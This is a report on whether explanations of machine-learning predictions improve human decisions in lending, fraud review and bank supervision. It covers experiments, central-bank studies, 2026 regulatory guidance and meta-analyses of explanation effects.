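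The comparison group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used it. A second group saw which features the algorithm had considered, how important each was and in which direction it counted, much as in a feature attribution. A third group saw a combination of the two, and a fourth also saw the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the share of participants who challenged each wrong decision, with differences from the first group in percentage points:

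| Error | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning slightly helped people notice a false entry, such as a debt collection that had never happened, but made it harder to notice faulty reasoning. In one case, the algorithm rejected an applicant because of debt collection accounts, without considering that the applicant had an income of £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know the rule check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule is sensible. More information may also make an error harder to find.

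More than 90% of every group accepted the correct decisions, so the first group did not do better just by objecting to everything. The people who saw more about the algorithm's reasoning were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, even though they were worse at it overall.

The study had no group without explanations, and the researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their simplified prediction of missed payments. Its lesson for loan officers is still plausible. A list of the factors that most influenced a model's prediction draws attention to what the model used, so an experienced officer has to notice without help that income is missing.

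### Loan officers with more to read

The best result for explanations in finance comes from *1 + 1 > 2?*, which reports an experiment by Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the loan officers had, whether the officers worked with a model, and whether the model's decisions came with explanations. The shorter version of an applicant's record contained 12 facts, such as income and repayment history. The longer version added about 60 that most loan officers never see, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited shopping centres or hospitals.

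W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Officers with the longer record | 10.6% |
| The model with the longer record | 5.2% |
| Officers with the longer record, the model and explanations | 3.1% |

By these figures, the officers and the model achieved complementary performance. The article reports an improvement of 7.3 points over unaided officers, although the rates differ by 7.5 points.

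The explanations seem to have been necessary for this result. When officers had the longer record without explanations, or explanations with only the shorter record, they could not improve on the model's decisions. The article gives no default rate for officers who had the longer record and the prediction but no explanation. If their rate matched the model's 5.2%, the explanations lowered the default rate by about two percentage points.

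Lu and Zhang found that officers with both began to connect unfamiliar facts with others they had overlooked, and sometimes corrected the model's mistakes as a result. The model relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and the gap between men and women narrowed when officers reconsidered. Fraud analysts had less to discover, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect this is because the merchant's model picks up the same signals as the analysts do.

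However, a low default rate doesn't necessarily mean that officers made good decisions. Only approved loans can default, so officers can lower the rate by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid. The article doesn't report approval rates, so the lender's gain and the harm to refused applicants remain uncertain.

The explanations may also have worked, regardless of their content, by making the officers stop and think. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a later field experiment by Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the model's advice instead of accepting it automatically. If encouragement alone has that effect, the microloan result may owe less to the content of the explanations. Sham explanations like those in the second fraud experiment would have tested this.

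### Explanations that people would rather not see

Loan officers also have to want an explanation for it to help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using a model's risk predictions. When explanations showed that the model penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned the lender more.

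When participants' bonuses depended on loan repayment, they still sought the model's predictions but avoided the explanations. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that they chose to follow the model rather than find out whether it was biased. They avoided the explanations less when these looked purely financial or when the borrowers' sex and race were hidden, which suggests that they were avoiding a moral conflict rather than extra reading.

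In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. When a lender shows explanations only on request, its staff may therefore seldom open them, especially if their pay depends on how many loans are repaid.

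## What do explanations give public supervisors of banks?

Explanations have helped supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) find errors in banks' reports, and they can show which features a bank's model relies on. It is less clear whether they improve decisions about banks, because the main studies by central bank staff did not compare supervisors with and without explanations.

Supervisors use explanations in two kinds of work. A supervisor may run its own model to decide which banks need attention, in which case the explanation is about a bank. It may also examine a model that a bank uses, such as one for approving mortgages, to find out whether the bank can rely on that model.

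### Predicting which banks will get into trouble

Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, developed an early-warning model at the Bank of England. They found only 21 bank failures since 2001, even counting bailouts and rescue mergers. That was too few to train a model on, so they predicted supervisors' ratings instead. The Financial Services Authority, which supervised British banks at the time, scored each bank's overall risk on a ten-level scale, and Suss and Treitel counted a score of 8 or more as distress. Their data contain 3,181 quarterly records for 170 banks from 2006 to 2012, and more than half of these records show a bank in distress.

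Each record has 31 features. Twenty-six describe the bank, including its capital, profits and loan-to-deposit ratio, and many of these come from confidential reports to regulators. The other five describe the British economy. All the features date from a year before the rating, so the model predicts the rating a year ahead.

The best single method of the six that Suss and Treitel compared was a random forest. It grows many decision trees, each from a random sample of the records and a random choice of features at each split. The estimated probability of distress is the share of trees that predict it. Suss and Treitel tested the models only on banks and quarters left out of the training data. Otherwise a model could have scored well on a bank just because the training data included the same bank in a neighbouring quarter.

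### Missed cases and false alarms

A warning system also needs a cut-off, the probability at which it flags a bank. The table compares the random forest with logistic regression, the traditional method for this task:

| Model and cut-off | Distressed banks missed | Other banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 50% | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Logistic regression, 50% | 20.0% | 33.2% |
| Random forest, 25% | 2.2% | 73.0% |
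| Logistic regression, 25% | 6.7% | 55.5% |

Suss and Treitel assume that missing a distressed bank is worse than raising a false alarm, and they tried weighting a miss from 1 to 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. If half the banks were heading for distress, lowering the random forest's cut-off from 50% to 25% would be worthwhile when a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

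The random forest's advantage grew as missed cases were given more weight. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because at a 25% cut-off the random forest flags more banks of both kinds than the regression does. The regression would also miss fewer banks with a lower cut-off. The random forest's higher AUC is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on any one cut-off.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in calmer times. Suppose a supervisor watches 120 banks, six of which are heading for distress, and the error rates stay the same. With a cut-off of 50%, the random forest would flag five of the six and 38 of the others. The supervisor would then have to decide which of the 43 warnings to take seriously, and an explanation might help.

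### What drives the warnings

Suss and Treitel calculated Shapley values for every record they tested and then averaged their sizes to find which features mattered most overall. The five economic features account for 43% of the total, and growth in real earnings alone accounts for 17%. Earnings growth matters much less in the logistic regression. The random forest uses it mostly in combination with other features, such as unemployment and the bank's loans relative to its retail deposits.

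This ranking is of limited use for choosing which bank to visit. Earnings growth is the same for every bank in a given quarter, so it helps explain why warnings multiply in a bad year, but not why one bank looks riskier than another. To compare banks, the supervisor needs a local explanation that uses the other banks in the same quarter as background data. The interventional version of SHAP would then give the economic features an attribution of zero and attribute the whole difference between the bank and the others to facts about the bank. Suss and Treitel published only averages, but their method already produces a list of reasons for each bank.

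A supervisor could use such a list to decide what to read first. For example, if a thin capital buffer and a large trading book contribute most to the warning, the supervisor can start with the bank's capital plans and market positions. Suss and Treitel suggest that supervisors could use the warnings to allocate staff and intervene early.

Like the reasons for a churn score, the list would not tell the supervisor what to do about the risk. Suss and Treitel note that supervisors may want to know how far extra capital would lower a bank's risk, and that a linear model makes this easier to work out. But even a clear coefficient can mislead. In their own logistic regression, a larger capital buffer above the required minimum goes with less distress, while a higher ratio of top-quality capital goes with more. The second result need not mean that capital makes a bank weaker. Supervisors may have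 demanded more capital from banks they already considered risky, or the overlapping measures of capital may have distorted each other's coefficients.

Shapley values are also easy to misread, even for specialists. Suss and Treitel tested which features matter by relating distress to the features' Shapley values. They write that a rise in the Shapley value for the capital buffer lowers the odds of distress by 28%, but the coefficient of 1.275 in their table means that the odds rise by that much. A larger capital buffer lowers the risk, but a higher Shapley value for the buffer always means that it pushed the predicted risk up.

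### What the early-warning model leaves out

The model's inputs do not cover the quality of a bank's management, its governance or its culture. Suss and Treitel suggest adding text about these. They also warn that the data come from a highly unusual period and expect the economy to matter less in ordinary years. Accuracy fell substantially when they trained the models on eight quarters and predicted the next four, which is closer to how a supervisor would use them. The drop was partly due to having less training data.

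A deeper limitation is that the model predicts supervisors' opinions. Suss and Treitel checked that the Financial Services Authority had rated Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS appropriately around the time the banks failed. They also found that the ratings correlated in the expected direction, but weakly (−0.24), with a standard measure of a bank's distance from insolvency. If supervisors in those years overlooked some kind of risk, the model has probably learned to overlook it too. Explanations of its warnings would not reveal the gap, because they cover only what the model uses.

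### Finding errors in banks' reports

Supervisors can check an explanation more easily when it concerns a reported figure. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes two data-checking systems at the ECB and what their users need from explanations.

One system checks the figures that banks report to their supervisors. Its models learn to predict some of these figures from others, so a figure far from its prediction may be a mistake. The explanation lists the features that influenced the prediction and gives a plausible value for the figure. The supervisor's staff can then ask the bank about a specific figure and say what value they expected.

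Mougan and colleagues report two small user studies. In one, ECB experts used patterns that the models had found to write new checks, which the ECB has since adopted. In the other, experts took some of the suspicious figures to the banks and uncovered misreporting, which led to corrections. Neither study had a comparison group, so experts given a list of suspicious figures and no explanations might have found the same errors.

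Explanations are better suited to this work than to predicting distress, because someone can find out within days whether the number was wrong. The explanation only has to show staff where to look, as at the medical device maker.

The other system looks for errors in a database of securities, such as shares and bonds. Its model flags records that probably need correction, and a counterfactual explanation suggests which entry to change. The developers had to restrict these suggestions so that they would not, for example, change the country in which a company issued a bond or date the bond before the company existed.

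Different users need different things from these systems:

- Data scientists use SHAP values to look for faulty features and to notice when the incoming data have changed.
- Subject experts need reasons for individual flags that they can compare with their own knowledge.
- Managers who decide whether to adopt a system need its overall benefits, error rates and risks, rather than reasons for single cases.
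- People who use the finished statistics need reliable data and advance notice of any sudden change in them.

Retraining creates a further problem for the experts, because training a model on newer data can change its explanation for a record that hasn't changed. Mougan and colleagues recommend monitoring for this. These changes matter to a supervisor when a bank asks why the authority's reasons differ from last year's.

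### Five questions about a mortgage model

When a supervisor examines a bank's own model, the reason for one prediction is only a starting point. Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, studied this problem with a model that predicts mortgage defaults. Jung and Bracke (2019), two members of the team, explain on the Bank of England's staff blog that the data covered six million British mortgages and that people ask five types of question:

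| Question | How the study approached it |
|---|---|
| Why did this borrower get this prediction? | Measure each feature's influence on that prediction |
| What drives the model's predictions in general? | Average the influences over thousands of borrowers |
| How does it differ from a simpler model? | Compare the averages for the two models |
| How does the model work? | Plot a feature's values against its influence, borrower by borrower |
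| What will it do in new conditions? | Run it on simulated data unlike the data used to train and test it |

Borrowers usually ask the question in the top row, and a bank's managers ask what drives the model's outputs in general. Jung and Bracke expect regulators to be interested in how the model works as well. Regulators also need to know how it would behave in a recession or after a sharp rise in interest rates, which they can't learn from a list of reasons for its outputs on today's borrowers.

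The team measured influence with Quantitative Input Influence, which estimates Shapley values by changing the model's inputs. Like LIME, it doesn't need access to the model's internals, which helps a supervisor when a bank has bought the model from another company.

The main drivers included the current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, which matches earlier research on defaults. The complex model and a simple linear one had similar drivers, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. This similarity is reassuring, although two models can rely on the same features and still treat individual borrowers differently. Bracke and colleagues found that the explanations varied considerably between groups of loans, so they sorted the loans into clusters with similar explanations.

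Plotting the influences showed why the fourth question is harder. In the linear model, predicted risk changes with the interest rate along a straight line, but in the complex model the points are scattered unevenly because the effect of the rate depends on the borrower's other features.

Suppose no borrower in the data paid an interest rate of 10%. A linear model extends its line to that rate, rightly or wrongly. A model made of decision trees treats 10% like any other rate above its highest split, so its prediction may stop rising just when borrowers start to struggle. Even an accurate explanation of past predictions does not show this, so the supervisor has to test the model at 10%.

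Bracke and colleagues conclude that notable uncertainties about the model remain. Jung and Bracke add that any account of how such a model works must be approximate. Bracke's team studied the model's behaviour and didn't test whether the explanations helped borrowers, bank managers or regulators make better decisions.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

A supervisor also has to consider who produced the explanation. A bank that wants its model approved has an interest in making it look sensible. Explanation methods often disagree, so the bank could show the supervisor whichever one gives the most acceptable reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people can manipulate black-box models to produce misleading explanations. Doctors and retention staff seldom face this problem, because their own organisation usually has no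 reason to deceive them.

One safeguard is to give supervisors practice with the methods. In *Unwrapping black-box models* (2022), Tejero, who works in banking supervision at Spain's central bank, trained a neural network on about 3.2 million Spanish mortgages and applied several common explanation methods to it. The network has 24,577 parameters for a supervisor to inspect, compared with 11 for a logistic regression with ten features. Tejero found that the methods helped in understanding the network but had limitations. For instance, methods that vary one feature at a time can create a mortgage with more years left to run than its original term. A supervisor who knows this can ask the bank how its method handles such cases.

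Better still, the supervisor can choose the cases for what-if tests, which staff at the Bank of England recommended after their 2026 simulation. The supervisor then doesn't have to rely on the supervised bank's choice of explanation.

### What regulators ask for

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They reviewed guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty models, in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Most of the guidance did not mention explainability directly, but it required boards to understand their models, independent staff to validate them and developers to document the models' assumptions and limits. A bank can hardly do these things with a model that nobody can explain.

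Under the guidance, banks should also apply stricter controls to riskier models. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, treats poor explainability as a source of complexity, and therefore of risk, in its 2023 principles. Banks may therefore face the strictest demands for explanation on the models they find hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting a bank use a complex model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanations if it clearly predicts better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its results, add human oversight and be ready to switch it off quickly. If the model helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, supervisors could limit how far it lowers that amount.

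Most of these safeguards don't depend on anyone understanding an individual prediction, which is a strength, but human oversight does. Reviewers who can't tell why a model reached its result have to judge the case from other information, and the fraud and loan experiments suggest they do this well only under some conditions. A regulator that accepts oversight in place of an explanation should therefore ask the bank how many of the model's errors its reviewers catch.

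An explanation for the regulator also differs from one for the customer. The FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019) suggests a rejected borrower will want a short summary of the main reasons, while regulators will look for evidence that someone at the firm is effectively accountable for the model. A bank can give every applicant clear reasons without having anyone effectively accountable for the model.

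On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued new guidance to replace their main document on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a model risk handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook's advice to decide whether a model's explainability suits its use.

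The new guidance is also less binding in practice. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but will criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. In November, the OCC published a separate framework for examiners who assess banks' use of the excluded systems. A decision-tree model that scores mortgages therefore falls under the April guidance, while an AI agent that processes the applications falls under the November framework. The uses covered by the framework include credit decisions and fraud detection, and one section deals with human control (OCC, 2026). The framework sets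 no new requirements, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that examiners may look for human approval of important decisions and for records that allow a bank to reconstruct what a system did.

The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect fraud. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, overrule it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. People significantly affected by a credit decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

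### How to test supervisors' decisions

A test of early warnings could use old bank records with the names removed, so that British supervisors don't immediately recognise banks such as Northern Rock. Supervisors would first choose which banks to investigate from the records alone. They would then choose again, some after seeing the model's warning and others after seeing the warning with its explanation. The researchers would score the choices by what later happened to the banks, such as an emergency injection of capital, because scoring them by later supervisory ratings would reward supervisors for agreeing with their colleagues. Panels of senior staff reviewed the official ratings in the British data, so the test should also measure whether any improvement in an individual's judgement remains after such a review.

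For banks' own models, researchers could give supervisors the files of several mortgage models, some sound and some with a deliberately hidden flaw, such as a feature that reveals the outcome or predictions that stop rising once the interest rate passes a certain level. One group would receive the usual documents and test results, a second would also receive feature attributions, and a third could run the models on its own cases. The researchers would count how many flaws each group found and how many sound models it rejected.

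Finding enough supervisors would be difficult. If one group found 50% of the faults and another 60%, a study would need nearly 400 judgements of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each supervisor judged ten faulty models, each group would need about 40 supervisors, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Few authorities could spare so many specialists, so several authorities would probably have to run the test together.

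## Why do explanations help in some experiments and not in others?

Adding an explanation to a prediction improves people's decisions only slightly on average, so many experiments would disagree by chance alone. The result also seems to depend on how much useful information people still leave unused after they have seen the prediction. There is much weaker evidence that people need feedback before they can use explanations well.

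### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis pools experiments that measure success in different units, so researchers convert each result to a common scale. They often use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the first section's example, a person made 70 correct decisions alone, the model made 80 and the two together made 76. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, *g* is 0.6 for the pair compared with the person and −0.4 for the pair compared with the model.

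Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better (*g* = −0.54).

Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, although nearly half the results came from people who had seen one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to what people and AI are each good at. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they compared experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two sets also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks,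 for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same three researchers, uses AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. It now covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results include a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

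That finding is little evidence about churn scores or credit models. The update covers only generative AI, such as language models, and excludes simple predictive models, so an experiment on a decision-tree churn score with a SHAP chart would not qualify. The comparison between experiments with and without explanations is also exploratory. The researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments one at a time, did not correct for the number of tests, and treat the differences as descriptive. The extra gain need not come from the explanations, because it is measured against people who had no AI at all. AI systems that explain their answers may also be better systems, or researchers may use them for tasks where AI helps more.

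### The gain over a prediction alone

A meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), comes closer to isolating what the explanation adds. It pooled 33 experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. A prediction with an explanation improved performance by *g* = 0.52 compared with no help. Adding the explanation to the prediction improved performance by only 0.09, based on 7,706 participants. With a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the smaller improvement is less than one extra correct decision per hundred.

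Even this small effect may be too high, because it was largest in the experiments with the weakest methods:

| Experiments | Effect of adding an explanation (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 |

The usual problems were that researchers poorly described how they assigned people to groups, removed participants after assignment, or did not write an analysis plan in advance. The differences between the three risk levels are statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect drops to 0.07 and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The differences between explanation types are not significant, so the table gives no reason to prefer feature attributions to counterfactuals.

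An effect this small would produce contradictory results even if explanations always worked equally well. Suppose the true effect is 0.09 and each experiment compares two groups of 50 people. About a third of the experiments would then show worse decisions with explanations than without. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, far more than in any experiment with doctors or fraud analysts.

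Haag's figures suggest that chance accounts for much of the disagreement between experiments. About half of the variation between the 68 pooled comparisons exceeded what chance would produce. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect hardly changed. A few unusual comparisons therefore seem to have caused most of the inconsistency, although removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more alike.

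The pooled experiments represent professional work poorly. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. This rule is sensible, but it excludes studies like those of the dermatologists and the fraud analysts, which had too few specialists to form separate groups.

### When the prediction has already helped

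The average may be small partly because the prediction brings most of the benefit by itself. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested 300 people recruited online. Half judged whether people in census records had a high income, and the other half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. Within each half, one group saw only the case, another also saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both plus an explanation. Everyone judged ten practice cases and then 50 test cases.

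The explanation was an anchor, a rule whose conditions determine the model's prediction regardless of the other features. One such rule might be that the model predicts a high income for anyone with an advanced degree and a large capital gain.

The income model was right about 84% of the time, and people who saw its predictions were clearly more accurate than those who did not. Adding the anchors did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.28). The reoffending model was right about 69% of the time, and people without help were right 64% of the time, so following every prediction would have raised accuracy by only about five points. Neither the predictions nor the explanations improved it significantly. In both tasks, people could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not significantly help them do so. With 50 people in each condition, the experiment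 could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's average.

Explanations are also more likely to look helpful when the model is much better than its users. Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the person and AI together. In such cases, an explanation can improve decisions just by persuading people to follow the AI, as seems to have happened when members of the public judged moles. To test whether explanations do more than persuade, Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants.

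### How much is left to gain?

Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate, before testing an explanation, how much it could possibly improve decisions. The method compares real people with an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. Write *R*(*V*) for the ideal reasoner's average payoff when the information *V* is available:

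*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [the highest expected payoff of any action, given *V* = *v*].

Without information about individual cases, the ideal reasoner has to treat them all alike, and the payoff is *R*(∅). With all the features *X*, the payoff is *R*(*X*). The difference, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from reading the cases well. Explanations can't raise the payoff by more than this because, as the first section explained, an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds no information about the outcome. The limit depends only on the task, so it is the same for SHAP, LIME and every other method.

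People already use some of this information without an explanation. To measure what they miss, Guo and colleagues give the ideal reasoner only the decisions *H* that people made with the features and the prediction. The value still available is then *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*). Suppose fraud analysts review 100 payments, 30 of them fraudulent, and each correct decision earns one point:

| Who decides | Information | Correct decisions |
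|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | Only the overall fraud rate | 70 |
| Analysts | Payment data and prediction | 75 |
| Ideal reasoner | Analysts' decisions and the explanation | 77 |
| Analysts | Payment data, prediction and explanation | 78 |
| Ideal reasoner | Payment data | 90 |

If nothing distinguishes the payments, the ideal reasoner approves them all and is right 70 times. With the payment data, it could be right up to 20 more times. The analysts already achieve five of those 20, so an explanation could add at most 15. If the ideal reasoner saw only the explanation and the analysts' decisions, it would be right two more times than the analysts. To gain more than that, the analysts would have to use the explanation to read the payment data better. In this example they gain three, a fifth of the possible 15.

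A doctor can also know things that are not in the record, such as how ill the patient looks. The ceiling *R*(*X*) is then too low, and Guo and colleagues raise it by giving the ideal reasoner people's decisions as well as the features. When the cases are texts or images, such as X-rays, each one is different, so an ideal reasoner could memorise the right answer for every case. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and choose groups that work almost as well on new data. The ceiling is an estimate because it depends on the grouping, and coarse groups can make it too low.

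One illustration of the method uses chest X-rays and the decision whether to take a tissue sample for a heart problem. Reading the cases perfectly would raise the average payoff by about a quarter compared with treating every patient alike, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation added little to the information already in the doctors' decisions. The examples contained more information on their own than LIME or SHAP did. The "doctors" were a set of rules applied to radiology reports, so the illustration shows how the method works rather than what real doctors would gain.

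### Two experiments with opposite results

Guo and colleagues then applied the method to two published experiments with real participants. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The table shows how accuracy changed when people saw an explanation:

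| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Words that mattered to the model | +10 points |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 points |
| Hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 points |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 point |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 points |

The method accounts for the contrast between the experiments fairly well. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value in the text. The highlighted words and the similar reviews contained a good part of what they had missed. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and in the experiment on that task, nearly all the explanations contained almost nothing that the participants' decisions didn't already reflect.

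A company could apply this reasoning before building anything by asking a small group of staff to decide with the prediction alone. It would then estimate what they miss and check whether the planned explanation contains any of it. The same reasoning may explain why explanations helped the loan officers with long records but not the fraud analysts.

However, Guo and colleagues analysed these experiments after the results were known, and two experiments are not enough to show that the method predicts well. They also had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews because the original data did not include them. The method cannot explain the seven-point gain from random highlighting, which contains no information about whether a review is fake.

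### The cost of checking an answer

Fok and Weld, like Vasconcelos and colleagues, propose a more practical condition, which is that an explanation must make the answer easy to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, each uncaught mistake costs $100, and checking always reveals a mistake. Checking then saves an average of $10 per case. It isn't worthwhile if it takes $15 worth of staff time, but it is if an explanation reduces that to $5. An explanation that leaves the cost at $15 gives staff no reason to check, however accurately it describes the model.

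By this standard, most feature attributions are of little use. A fraud analyst can quickly confirm that a device was abroad, but not that this makes the payment fraudulent. The European Central Bank's data checks come closer to meeting the standard.

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people verify the answer, provided it is statistically related to the model's mistakes. Suppose a fraud model is wrong unusually often when its score rests mainly on the device's location. An analyst who knows this has good reason to doubt the score when the explanation lists location first, although that doesn't prove the particular payment is honest. This seems right in principle, but in practice the analyst has to learn the pattern, which is harder than checking a fact.

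Random highlighting worked nearly as well as highlighting the words that mattered, though the margins of error overlap (7 to 13 points for the real words, 3 to 10 for the random ones). Both sides have trouble explaining this, because random highlighting neither helps people check the answer nor contains information about the model's mistakes. People may have trusted the prediction more because it seemed to come with reasons, or read the reviews more carefully because something was highlighted. Either way, without a sham explanation for comparison, researchers can easily attribute a gain to what an explanation says when it came from merely showing one.

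### How explanations redirect attention

An explanation may also change how much weight people give to the facts of a case. Haag describes an experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz in which explanations of an AI's predictions changed how people weighed information in an investment task and sometimes made their decisions worse. In the experiments by Weerts and colleagues, SHAP values also shifted people's attention but did not improve their accuracy.

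Whether the shift helps depends on what people were getting wrong before. It could help anaesthetists who give oxygen readings too little weight, but hinder credit reviewers when the model does not use an applicant's income. The average effect across both situations can be close to zero even if the explanation has a strong effect in each.

People may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that a payment is fraudulent, or odds of 4 to 1, and this estimate already includes a doubling of the odds because the device is in a foreign country. An analyst who reads the explanation and doubles the odds again arrives at 8 to 1, or about 89%. The analyst is now too confident, even though every fact in the explanation is correct. The experiments have not measured how often this happens.

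Haag suggests that explanations work best when their form suits the task. In Herm's experiment with medical images, people performed better and reported less mental effort when they saw which parts of the input counted for or against a prediction than when they saw how the whole model worked or what would change its output. Explanations of what would change the output may be more useful to people who are exploring or learning. Such differences between tasks could explain why no type of explanation did reliably better than the others across all tasks. But Haag did not rate how well the explanation suited the task in each experiment, so the idea is untested on the pooled data.

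### Learning from feedback

In most experiments, people never find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn which explanations accompany wrong predictions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether this mattered. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

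In experiments where people saw explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). They did better when people got both explanations and feedback (*g* = 0.30), although the margin of error includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

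The idea is plausible and fits Guo and colleagues' argument that people can't use an explanation to judge a prediction if they know nothing about how features and predictions relate to outcomes. But the evidence is limited. The favourable figure comes from 24 of the 370 results, and none of the 74 papers reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Experiments with feedback may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics one at a time, and feedback was still associated with better results, but these checks can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

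Their analysis also differs from Haag's in comparing the pair with whichever of the person and the AI does better alone, rather than with people who saw only the prediction. A positive result could therefore mean that people with feedback learned when to trust the AI and that the explanations contributed little.

Feedback did not make explanations helpful in every experiment. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every choice whether they had been right, and still found no significant benefit from explanations. They also discuss five earlier papers on whether explanations improve decisions. Only two reported a benefit, and neither gave participants feedback. Two of the other three gave feedback but reported no benefit. Five papers are too few to settle the matter, but they make it unlikely that feedback alone is enough.

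An experiment with four groups could answer the question. All four would see the prediction, two would also see an explanation, and one group with explanations and one without would learn the correct answer after every case. If Berger and colleagues are right, the explanation should help people more when they get feedback, and the difference should grow as they work through the cases. Most published experiments report only an average over all cases, which would hide such learning. In three experiments where Berger and colleagues had results for each case, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful information to learn from.

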